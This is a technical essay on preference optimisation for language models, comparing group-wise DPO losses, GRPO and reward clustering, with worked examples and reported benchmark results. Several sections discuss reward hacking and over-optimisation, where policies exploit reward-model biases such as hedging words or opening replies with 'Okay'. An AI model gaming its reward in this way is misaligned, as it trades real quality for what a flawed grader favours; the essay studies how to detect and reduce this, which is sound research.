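Keeping only one pair of responses wastes the other candidates. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares four losses that use more of them. A reward model ranks the candidates, the top $k$ form a preferred set $P$, and the bottom $k$ form a rejected set $N$. The developer then discards the scores and the order within each set. If a verifier is used instead, the correct responses form $P$ and the incorrect ones form $N$, and the two sets may differ in size.

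Writing $\bar u_P$ and $\bar u_N$ for the average implicit scores of the two sets, the losses for one prompt are

$$L_{\text{Margin}} = -\log\sigma(\bar u_P - \bar u_N)$$

$$L_{\text{All-Pairs}} = \frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N} -\log\sigma(u_i-u_j)$$

$$L_{\text{Softmax}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} -\log\sigma\Big(u_i - \log\sum_{j\in N}e^{u_j}\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{MPO}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{u_i}}{\sum_{m\in P\cup N}e^{u_m}}$$

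MPO stands for Multi-Preference Optimization. With one response on each side, all four reduce to DPO.

Suppose the two preferred responses have $u$ = 0.5 and −0.2, and the two rejected ones have 0.1 and −0.4. All-Pairs compares each preferred response with each rejected one, which gives gaps of 0.4, 0.9, −0.3 and 0.2. The corresponding losses are 0.513, 0.341, 0.854 and 0.598, which average 0.577. Margin first averages the scores within each group, which gives a single gap of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554. The table also shows how strongly each loss pushes the preferred responses up and the rejected ones down.

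| Loss | Value | Push up, u = 0.5 | Push up, u = −0.2 | Push down, u = 0.1 | Push down, u = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.554 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| All-Pairs | 0.577 | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.244 | 0.185 |
| Softmax | 0.942 | 0.259 | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.227 |
| MPO | 0.542 | 0.280 | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.158 |

All-Pairs and Softmax push the lagging preferred response harder, and Margin pushes both equally. MPO gives the leading response twice the weight of the lagging one, because its loss depends on the preferred set's total, which grows fastest when the largest term grows. A policy can therefore reach a low MPO loss by favouring a single preferred response, whereas the All-Pairs loss stays high until every preferred response ranks above every rejected one.

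The losses are expensive to compute directly, because the push on each response depends on all the others and the computer has to hold the whole group in memory. Splitting two sets of eight into separate pairs avoids this but produces 64 pairs, so the model processes 128 responses instead of 16. Leng and colleagues instead make a first pass to calculate every $u$ and the resulting weights. They then treat the weights as constants and process the responses one at a time. In the example, the second pass minimises

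$$-0.173\,u_1 - 0.256\,u_2 + 0.244\,u_3 + 0.185\,u_4$$

which has the same gradient as the All-Pairs loss. They recalculate the weights at every step. The extra pass makes training somewhat slower, but memory use hardly grows with the size of the group.

### Why averaging over pairs reduces noise

Training on one random pair per prompt gives a noisy estimate of the All-Pairs gradient. In the example, a random pair includes the response with $u$ = 0.5 half the time. Its weight is then 0.401 or 0.289, depending on its opponent, and otherwise it is 0. The average is 0.173, exactly its All-Pairs weight. The same holds for the full gradient, so with $\mu$ as the expected gradient,

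$$\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}}-\mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{All-Pairs}}-\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}}-g_{\text{All-Pairs}}\|^2$$

The last term cannot be negative, so All-Pairs has the same expected gradient and at most the same variance. In Leng and colleagues' runs, its gradients were also smaller and had fewer spikes.

The proof doesn't cover pairs made from the best and worst candidates, which have a different expected gradient. Averaging removes only the noise from choosing a pair, so if the reward model puts a bad response in the preferred set, All-Pairs averages over eight comparisons that all contain the same mistake.

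### What GroupDPO found

Leng and colleagues collected candidates from 16 open models and scored them with a newer Skywork reward model. They dropped prompts for which the scores of preferred and rejected responses overlapped. The 4B and 7B models trained on eight of each per prompt, and the 32B model on four of each. The table gives average scores on benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following. All the training methods except RFT combine the contrast with a supervised fine-tuning term on preferred responses.

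| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| RFT | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pairs | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| All-Pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |

Adding rejected responses clearly helped, since even DPO with random pairs beat RFT by three to six points. The gains from using groups instead of pairs were less consistent than Leng and colleagues claim. On the 4B model, no group method beat DPO with random pairs. On the larger models, using the best and worst candidates as the DPO pair cut All-Pairs' lead over DPO from 3.5 points to 1.5 at 7B and from 3.1 to 1.2 at 32B. At 32B, Margin fell behind this stronger version of DPO and Softmax matched it.

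Most of the gain was in mathematics. On the 32B model, All-Pairs beat random-pair DPO by 6.8 points on mathematics and 0.5 points on everything else, and the researchers had used mathematics results to choose which checkpoint to report. The 7B group runs also trained on eight times as many responses as DPO over the same number of steps, so some of the improvement may come from the extra responses. The choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the loss. All-Pairs scored 52.0 on the 7B model with $\beta = 2$ but 45.6 with $\beta = 15$.

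Larger groups brought diminishing returns. On the 7B model, All-Pairs scored 50.6 with four responses per prompt, 51.7 with eight and 52.0 with sixteen. Softmax peaked at 51.8 with eight and fell to 50.9 with sixteen. Eight responses therefore seem enough to get most of the benefit without doubling the group to sixteen.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. The model generated eight new responses to each prompt, and a verifier divided them into preferred and rejected groups. RFT scored 43.1, DPO scored 45.7, and the four group losses scored between 46.6 and 47.6.

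### Collapse without a likelihood term

The supervised fine-tuning term turned out to be essential. Without it, all four group losses ruined the 7B model, while single-pair DPO stayed stable.

| 7B model, no likelihood term | Early or best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| Margin | 42.2 | 2.1 |
| All-Pairs | 45.7 | 11.3 |
| Softmax | 46.1 | 8.8 |
| MPO | 42.7 | 4.5 |

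Training can widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses by making the preferred ones less likely and the rejected ones even less likely, because the losses, like a reward model's loss, depend only on differences between scores. This shifts probability to responses in neither set. Leng and colleagues found that the preferred responses' $u$ dropped sharply without the likelihood term and mostly held up with it.

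Preferred responses can become less likely during training, which researchers call likelihood displacement. This also happens when each training example is a single pair rather than a group. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) first trained a model for one step on one pair. As intended, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. When they trained for one step on a whole dataset, many of the preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities between responses, since lowering the probability of one also affects others that resemble it.

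The likelihood term prevents the collapse by training the model to imitate the preferred responses. The published group methods therefore combine RFT with contrastive training, and the policy can learn any quirk that the reward model favours through both.

### GRPO as a contrast between groups

Reinforcement learning with a verifier makes much the same contrast. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, prove that GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 is a weighted preference optimisation between the correct and incorrect groups. If a share $p$ of the $G$ responses is correct, the rewards have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages are

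$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

With two correct responses out of eight, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. The total advantages of the correct and incorrect responses are equal in magnitude, at 3.46 and −3.46.

This connects GRPO closely to the Margin loss. Leaving aside GRPO's clipping and KL penalty and any adjustment for length, one GRPO update on fresh samples follows

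$$G\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{P}\nabla\log\pi(y) - \operatorname{mean}_{N}\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big]$$

Margin has the same expression in brackets but multiplies it by $\beta\,\sigma(\bar u_N-\bar u_P)$. The two updates therefore have the same direction but different sizes. Margin's update shrinks as the policy separates the groups relative to the reference model. GRPO's update is largest when half the responses are correct and is zero when all of them are correct or all are wrong. GRPO also draws new responses throughout training, whereas offline preference optimisation reuses the original ones.

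Deng and colleagues also found a mild form of likelihood displacement in GRPO. They made a single update on each of many mathematics questions and measured how the probability of the correct responses changed. For some questions it barely rose, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it often fell. The incorrect responses to these questions tended to be nearly right, and one had the right answer in the wrong format. Penalising such a response also penalises the steps it shares with the correct ones.

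When Deng and colleagues removed the penalty entirely, training another small model on only the correct responses, its average performance fell by 1.3% relative to GRPO. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that most held back the correct responses worked better, and improved results for models from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

### Which response to reject

Drawing more candidates gives a better preferred response, but it also makes the lowest-scoring one more extreme. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects DPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as scored by ArmoRM. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares answers to 805 questions, was 45.2% with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Larger samples nevertheless gave a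 lower training loss.

They then kept the highest-scoring of 400 responses as the preferred one and varied the rejected one.

| Score of the rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

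Xiao and colleagues recommend using a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean, which also did well when they tested 21 pairings on each of four models with 200 samples. In this table, though, rejected responses anywhere from that point up to the mean work almost equally well. Avoiding both the worst outliers and responses nearly as good as the preferred one matters most.

Their simpler rule is to draw five responses at random, use the worst as the rejected response, and choose the preferred response from all the samples. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below, but the table suggests this hardly matters. With this rule, results mostly kept improving as the number of samples rose from five to 200.

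Xiao and colleagues argue that extreme pairs fail because a very large gap in reward leaves DPO little to learn. Their argument is only suggestive, because they put the reward model's scores into a loss that doesn't use them. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 responses is obviously broken, so the policy can learn to avoid it without learning what separates a good answer from an ordinary one.

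This need not conflict with Leng and colleagues' finding that best-against-worst pairs beat random ones on their larger models. Their candidate responses came from many models, and Xiao and colleagues also got good results by pairing the best and worst of five to 20 samples. Group-wise training offers some protection against outliers, since a set of eight rejected responses also includes ordinary weak answers.

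The preferred responses carry the same risk as best-of-N, since the highest-scoring of 200 samples may rank first because of the reward model's errors. An AI judge with similar biases could miss the problem.

### Why discarding scores does not prevent reward hacking

Discarding a reward model's scores after grouping responses removes some of its errors, but a policy can still exploit errors in the grouping. ArmoRM's top four answers to the Wimbledon question are all champions, so group training would treat Djokovic and Hsieh as equally good despite the large gap in their scores. But the bottom four include Farah and Cabal, who also won, and training would reject them along with Sock and Hingis, who didn't. Merging scores into more than two levels can reduce such errors.

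A systematic bias also survives the division into groups. In the earlier example, the reward model ranks every reply opening with "Okay" above all others, and 5% of replies open that way. On average, 0.8 of 16 candidates do so, and practically all of these land in the preferred set of eight. The word opens 10% of preferred replies and no rejected ones. With best-of-16, it would open 56% of the selected replies, which is far more. But the signal in the groups is perfectly consistent, and widening the gap between preferred and rejected replies can always lower the DPO loss a little further.

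Over-optimisation can happen even without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4's preferences to estimate true quality. They compared DPO with SLiC, which stops widening a pair's gap in $u$ once it reaches 1, and IPO, which penalises any departure from a gap of 1.

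Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. In runs with a weak KL constraint, it often peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, $d(a-b\log d)$, fitted the curves well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the patterns in DPO and RLHF identical, but these fits can't establish that.

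The 1B model deteriorated soonest. IPO deteriorated less than DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the curves but didn't remove the problem. The experiments mostly used old models and one task, with a few runs on Gemma 2 2B and on a dialogue dataset, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues explain the decline with a prompt that has three possible responses, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B meets this condition, but so does one that almost always answers C and gives A and B equally rarely. Nothing in the preference data favours C or prevents the policy from choosing it.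 Kim and colleagues prove more generally that an optimal DPO policy can distribute probability in any way among responses outside the data.

In RLHF, the KL penalty would discourage a sudden move to C because training samples responses from the current policy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show why DPO's own penalty is weaker. Let $\rho$ be the difference between the two responses' values of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Close to the reference model, the DPO loss is approximately

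$$0.693 - \tfrac12\beta\rho + \tfrac18\beta^2\rho^2$$

The second term rewards separating the pair, and the third restrains it. The third term works like a KL penalty if the pairs come from the current policy. In a fixed dataset, the pairs come from an earlier model, so the restraint weakens as the policy drifts from that model. In a small example with four possible actions and a low $\beta$, the third term could even work against the KL penalty.

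Nguyen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' ratios $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, up to a cap. If each response has become half as likely, the pair's weight falls to a quarter. They report that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when $\beta$ is small, and that it outperforms earlier remedies.

Sampling new pairs from the current policy is a more direct remedy but brings other risks. Developers who repeat DPO usually use each trained model as the next reference model. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), any bias learned from noisy preferences then enters the next round's objective and can grow. A large $\beta$ in the first stage may not be a safe precaution, because *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training increased reward hacking in reasoning models later trained online.

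GroupDPO's results show a possible sign of over-optimisation even with the likelihood term. With $\beta = 2$, the 7B Margin model's average fell from 49.8 at step 500 to 47.8 at the end, and its mathematics average fell from 50.6 to 46.5. With $\beta = 15$, the overall average fell by only half a point between the two reported checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint was chosen for its high mathematics score, which exaggerates the drops but doesn't explain why they shrink as $\beta$ grows. These benchmarks can detect a loss of ability, but probably not a stylistic habit such as opening with "Okay".

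Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relation, among models of the same size, between the win rate and how often the implicit score ranked pairs correctly. The training loss predicted the win rate no better. A developer therefore has to compare several checkpoints, including early ones, using a measure of quality that was not used to choose the pairs.

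## Clustering reward scores into levels

Splitting candidates into a preferred and a rejected set removes the small differences within each set, but it usually sorts the responses to every prompt into two groups whose sizes the developer fixes in advance. Reward clustering, which Viswanathan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, merges scores that are probably equivalent, so the number and size of the groups depend on the scores. It works with an existing reward model and doesn't need a large new set of labels.

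### Discriminative ability and specificity

A reward model can fail to separate a good response from a bad one, or it can separate two responses that are equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two faults separately. Let $u(y)$ be the true quality of a response, and let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance, so that a smaller gap in score counts as a tie. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

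$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a)-r(b)>\epsilon \;\big|\; u(a)>u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\epsilon \;\big|\; u(a)=u(b)\big)$$

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

With a tolerance of zero, accuracy over all pairs is an average of the two measures, weighted by the share of pairs that differ in quality and the share that don't. If 30% of pairs are equally good, a model that orders every unequal pair correctly but never produces a tie is right 70% of the time. On a benchmark made up only of pairs with a clear winner, the same model gets 100%, even though it gives different rewards to equally good responses.

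GRPO magnifies small differences in score because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight responses are equally good, and four of them score 5.00 and four 5.01. The first four get an advantage of −1 and the others +1, as if the scores had been 0 and 10.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case from training a recommender on prompts that many people had answered. If the reward is the share of people who named an item, and only one list in a group of eight contains an item that anyone named, that list gets an advantage of 2.65 whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did. In one run with such fractional rewards, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. The researchers call this a worst case, since the same reward trained another model successfully once they controlled its output length. They still chose a reward of 0 or 1, for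 which the scaling of the advantage varies by a factor of at most 1.51 in groups of eight.

### What a threshold can gain

A simplified model shows how much merging could help. In it, responses are either good or bad, the reward model scores good ones one unit higher on average, and each score contains random noise spread evenly between −½ and ½. The two ranges of scores meet but don't overlap, so every good response outscores every bad one.

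For two equally good responses, the gap in score comes entirely from noise and lies between −1 and 1, with small gaps more likely than large ones. Working out the probabilities gives

$$\text{specificity} = 2\epsilon-\epsilon^2, \qquad \text{discriminative ability} = 1-\tfrac12\epsilon^2$$

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Specificity | Discriminative ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
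| 0.1 | 19% | 99.5% | 59% |
| 2/3 | 89% | 78% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The average peaks at 5/6, so no tolerance makes the raw score good at both tasks. A threshold halfway between the two levels gives every good response a 1 and every bad one a 0, which brings both measures to 100%.

The threshold has to be roughly correct. If it is off by a fraction $\delta$ of the distance between the levels, and good and bad pairs count equally, the average falls to $1-\delta+\tfrac12\delta^2$, which is below the raw score's best value once $\delta$ exceeds 0.18. A threshold through the middle of one level, at $\delta = 0.5$, gives an average of only 62.5%.

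With normally distributed noise, some bad responses outscore good ones, so neither version is perfect. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the halfway threshold still has the higher average for any amount of noise and any tolerance below the distance between the levels. If the levels are four standard deviations of noise apart, the threshold achieves about 95.5% on both measures, while the raw score at its best tolerance achieves 88% discriminative ability and 90% specificity. However, merging orders fewer unequal pairs correctly than the raw score with no tolerance, which gets 99.8% of them right.

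This theorem supports the method less than it may seem to. Setting its threshold requires knowing where the true levels lie, and a developer doesn't know this. The average is also a lenient measure, since a useless reward model that gave every response the same score would have a specificity of 100% and an average of 50%.

### The algorithm

Reward clustering looks for levels in the scores of each group of candidates:

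1. The reward model scores each response several times with dropout, which randomly switches off a small part of the network. The variation between passes gives a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each score $\mu_i$.
2. For each pair of responses, the developer calculates the probability that their true scores lie within $\Delta$ of each other. Treating the scores as independent and normally distributed, and writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

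$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

3. Starting with each response in its own cluster, the algorithm repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. It uses complete linkage, which judges two clusters by their least similar pair. It stops before any cluster would contain a pair whose probability is $p^*$ or lower.
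4. It ranks the clusters by mean score and gives them consecutive integers as rewards.
5. GRPO trains the policy on the integers.

Complete linkage prevents chains. If A is close to B and B is close to C, a looser rule could merge all three even though A and C are far apart.

The researchers ran four passes with 2% dropout on each response. They chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts on which they had marked the equivalent responses. They set $\Delta$ to 10 for two versions of Skywork, 5 for another open reward model called GRM, and 0.08 for ArmoRM. They set $p^*$ to 0.6 for GRM and 0.8 for the others.

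Because this rule merges two responses only with high confidence that their scores are close, a less certain reward model produces more levels. With $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$, two responses with identical scores would not be merged if each score had a standard deviation above about 5.5. A developer who wanted to merge responses whenever the reward model couldn't distinguish them would need a different rule.

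The variation between dropout passes is also a rough measure of the reward model's uncertainty, not a proper estimate, because developers usually train reward models without dropout. A bias that the whole network shares will appear in every pass and won't show up in the standard deviation, so only $\Delta$ offers any protection against it.

### Clustering the Wimbledon answers

The seven Skywork V1 scores for "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" show how the algorithm can both improve and worsen the scores. The example uses the Skywork settings, $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$, and assumes every score has a standard deviation of 2, so two scores can merge if they are less than 7.6 points apart.

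Djokovic and Strýcová merge first, with a gap of 0.4 points and a 99.9% probability of equivalence. Sock and Farah merge next, then Hingis and Cabal join them. Hsieh joins the top cluster last, with an 86% probability of being equivalent to Djokovic. The two clusters can't merge because Djokovic and Hingis are 20.6 points apart.

| Answer | Skywork V1 score | Advantage from raw scores | Level | Advantage from levels | Advantage from a verifier |
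|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | −1.3 | +1.39 | 2 | +1.15 | +0.63 |
| Barbora Strýcová | −1.7 | +1.34 | 2 | +1.15 | +0.63 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | −8.2 | +0.52 | 2 | +1.15 | +0.63 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | −15.4 | −0.38 | 1 | −0.87 | +0.63 |
| Jack Sock (wrong) | −18.8 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.87 | −1.58 |
| Robert Farah | −19.3 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | +0.63 |
| Martina Hingis (wrong) | −21.9 | −1.20 | 1 | −0.87 | −1.58 |

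The three highest-scoring champions now get the same reward, and Farah no longer ranks below Sock. But Cabal and Farah share a level with the two wrong answers. Cabal's penalty more than doubles, while Hingis's shrinks.

By the two measures, clustering is a slight improvement on this prompt. If gaps below 10% of the range count as ties, specificity rises from 9% to 45% and discriminative ability falls from 90% to 60%, so their average rises from 50% to 53%. But a better average doesn't guarantee a better update. Here the push towards correct answers gets weaker, as the advantages of the five champions add up to +2.0 with the raw scores and +1.7 with the levels, compared with +3.2 with a verifier.

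The result is the same for any standard deviation up to about 2.6. At 4, Hsieh and Cabal would each have their own level, and Cabal would again earn more than the wrong answers. By contrast, ArmoRM's scores for these seven answers lie within 0.053 of one another, which is less than its $\Delta$ of 0.08. Unless dropout moved the scores by more than about 0.02, every answer would be on the same level, and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

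### Results on tied answers

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on the "Ties" part of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with one or more correct answers and at least three wrong ones. They treated all correct answers as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad, and set the tolerance to 10% of the spread in scores for the prompt. The last column gives the benchmark's own score.

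| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average | Benchmark's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

The average rises for every model, and GRM changes most, but the benchmark's own score falls for every model. That score is a weighted sum with 60% of the weight on accuracy, and a prompt counts as accurate only if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Merging one correct answer with one wrong answer therefore fails the whole prompt, and GRM's accuracy drops from 83.3% to 35.3%. The researchers object, fairly, that this score leaves a lot of oversensitivity unpenalised, but some of the mergers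 do remove correct distinctions.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many pairs are really tied. Clustering raises GRM's specificity by 37.1 points and lowers its discriminative ability by 14.4 points, so it makes GRM right more often overall if more than about 28% of pairs are tied. The break-even point is similar for ArmoRM and Skywork V2, and about 15% for Skywork V1. When answers are either right or wrong, at least half of all pairs are tied, whatever the success rate. Exact ties are probably much rarer in open-ended writing, so the case for clustering is weaker there.

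Simpler treatments did worse. Splitting the scores at the median, much as group-wise preference optimisation does when it rejects the bottom half, cut discriminative ability to 66–68% for all four models and gave specificities of only 59–60%. Averaging four dropout scores without clustering did not improve the average, so the benefit comes from the merging, not the repeated scoring.

More dropout passes didn't improve specificity for Skywork V1, which stayed between 43.3% and 43.6% with three to twelve passes. But for the same model with the default four passes, specificity was 43.6% in this test and 52.5% in the main results. At 43.6%, clustering hardly changes the raw scores, so the test provides little evidence about how many passes a setting that merges more scores would need.

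### A reward for hedging

In the next experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues gave reward models a known fault, a preference for hedging. They sampled responses to prompts with precise, checkable instructions and sorted them by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most preference pairs contained a correct response and an incorrect one in the same style. The rest contained a hedged response and an equally correct confident one, with the hedged one labelled as preferred. These spurious pairs made up 10% of one dataset and 20% of another. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on each dataset, then trained policies against it, with three runs for each setting.

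With 20% spurious pairs, policies trained on the raw scores improved at first, then hedged more and more and followed instructions less well. With 10%, performance also declined, but the policies didn't obviously overuse hedging. Clustering the scores limited hedging and preserved performance on the main task. Clipping the most extreme scores, a simpler defence, worked well with 10% spurious pairs but very badly with 20%.

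One prompt was a riddle whose answer was a casino. By step 112, the policy trained on raw scores was writing "You could be a Casino possibly" and explaining each clue as "possibly due to" something. The policy trained on levels was answering directly by step 64, with a little hedging in the explanation, and gave the same response at step 112.

GRPO's scaling can explain why the damage comes late in training. Suppose that following the instructions adds 15 points to a score and hedging adds 4. Early on, a group contains successes and failures, and most of the variation in scores comes from whether the responses follow the instructions. Later, all eight responses may succeed, four with hedging and four without. With raw scores, GRPO then gives the hedged responses an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1, so the entire update reinforces hedging. Clustering with the settings from the Wimbledon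 example merges scores 4 points apart, so all eight responses fall on one level and the policy doesn't change.

Clustering would not remove a larger bias. If hedging added 9 points, hedged successes would score 24, plain successes 15, hedged failures 9 and plain failures 0. Clustering would merge the closest two groups, plain successes and hedged failures, which are 6 points apart. Hedged successes would be left alone on the top level, which is worse than not clustering at all. So whether clustering would suppress a habit such as opening with "Okay" depends on how many points the reward model gives it.

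### The 24 training comparisons

In the most direct test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using GRPO with unmodified reward models, eight candidates per prompt and no verifier. Half of the 60,000 prompts were mathematics problems and instruction-following tasks, and half came from real chatbot conversations. They used four reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, with three runs per combination, and evaluated the policies on IFEval (instruction following), MATH and GSM8K. This makes 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. They count clustering as an improvement in ten, no change in fourteen and a decline in none.

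The table shows accuracy on MATH for three of the reward models, with the standard deviation across runs. The model scored 47.2 before training.

| Reward model | KL penalty $\beta$ | Raw scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
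| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |

The fourth row contradicts the claim that nothing got worse. Accuracy with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty fell by 18 points, but the researchers count this as no change because the spread across runs is so wide. That spread comes from one of the three runs failing, when its policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. By the same test, Skywork V1's gain of 0.7 points in the second row counts as an improvement because those runs happened to agree closely.

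Clustering did worse than raw scores even without the failed run. The three runs averaged 33.4, which adds up to 100.2, and no run can score below zero, so the other two averaged at most 50.1, compared with 51.6 for raw scores. Skywork V2 also did worse with clustering under the weaker penalty, though the ranges overlap there.

These results don't show that clustering makes training less stable. Viswanathan and colleagues report that policies trained on raw scores collapsed in the same way more often, and that the only other such collapse with clustered rewards involved ArmoRM under the weaker penalty. But with three runs per setting, a test based on overlapping spreads can barely detect occasional collapse, because each collapse widens the spread and makes overlap more likely. Reporting the number of failed runs separately would be more informative.

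The GRM results support the method best. Training on GRM's raw scores with the weaker penalty left the model 7.7 points below its starting point, and clustering recovered 6.4 of them. GRM's specificity had also risen the most of the four reward models, and Skywork V2's the least. This pattern fits the theory, but four reward models are too few to establish it. Raising the KL penalty without clustering helped more, taking GRM's result from 39.5 to 48.5. With the stronger penalty, clustering added half a point.

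### The cost of merging too much

Merging reward scores into one level discards the differences between them, and if a whole group of responses falls into one level, its rewards are all identical. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes that GRPO gets no advantage signal from such a group, which wastes the computation spent generating the responses. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discretisation may slow learning and so lower a model's peak ability.

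*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends replacing pass-or-fail rewards with graded ones, such as partial credit for the steps of a mathematical solution, so that two wrong attempts can still receive different scores. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, and a pass-or-fail reward provides no training signal in those groups. The guide also warns that policies can game graded rewards. In one of its own runs, the reward held at 0.50 while accuracy fell.

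The two recommendations are compatible if the gradations in score are meaningful. Partial credit helps when a higher score requires real progress towards the answer, and clustering helps when small differences in score are mostly noise or style. A learned reward model produces both kinds of difference, and $\Delta$ separates them only by size.

The choice of $\Delta$ is therefore the method's weakest point. Thirteen prompts are too few to choose a value that has to suit mathematics, instructions and casual conversation, particularly when Bradley-Terry scores can have a different spread for each prompt. The theory also assumes equal noise at every quality level and, for the most part, only two levels. All the training runs used one starting model and one algorithm, GRPO. The reported increase in running time is a modest 15%, but this estimate is rough because throughput, which fell from 64.3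 to 55.8 prompts per minute, varied by about 8 prompts per minute between runs.

### Reward models trained on ordered levels

A developer can train the reward model to recognise ties instead of merging scores afterwards. Annotators often record how much better one response is, or that the two are about equal. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Bradley-Terry training discards most of this information, and they propose a framework that can use such labels, including ties.

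Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat the labels as ordered categories. The reward model still gives each response a number, and the gap $s = r(a)-r(b)$ still determines the prediction, but learned thresholds divide the possible gaps into levels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". If the innermost thresholds are $-\zeta$ and $\zeta$, the probability that a person calls the responses about equal is

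$$P(\text{about equal}) = \sigma(\zeta-s)-\sigma(-\zeta-s)$$

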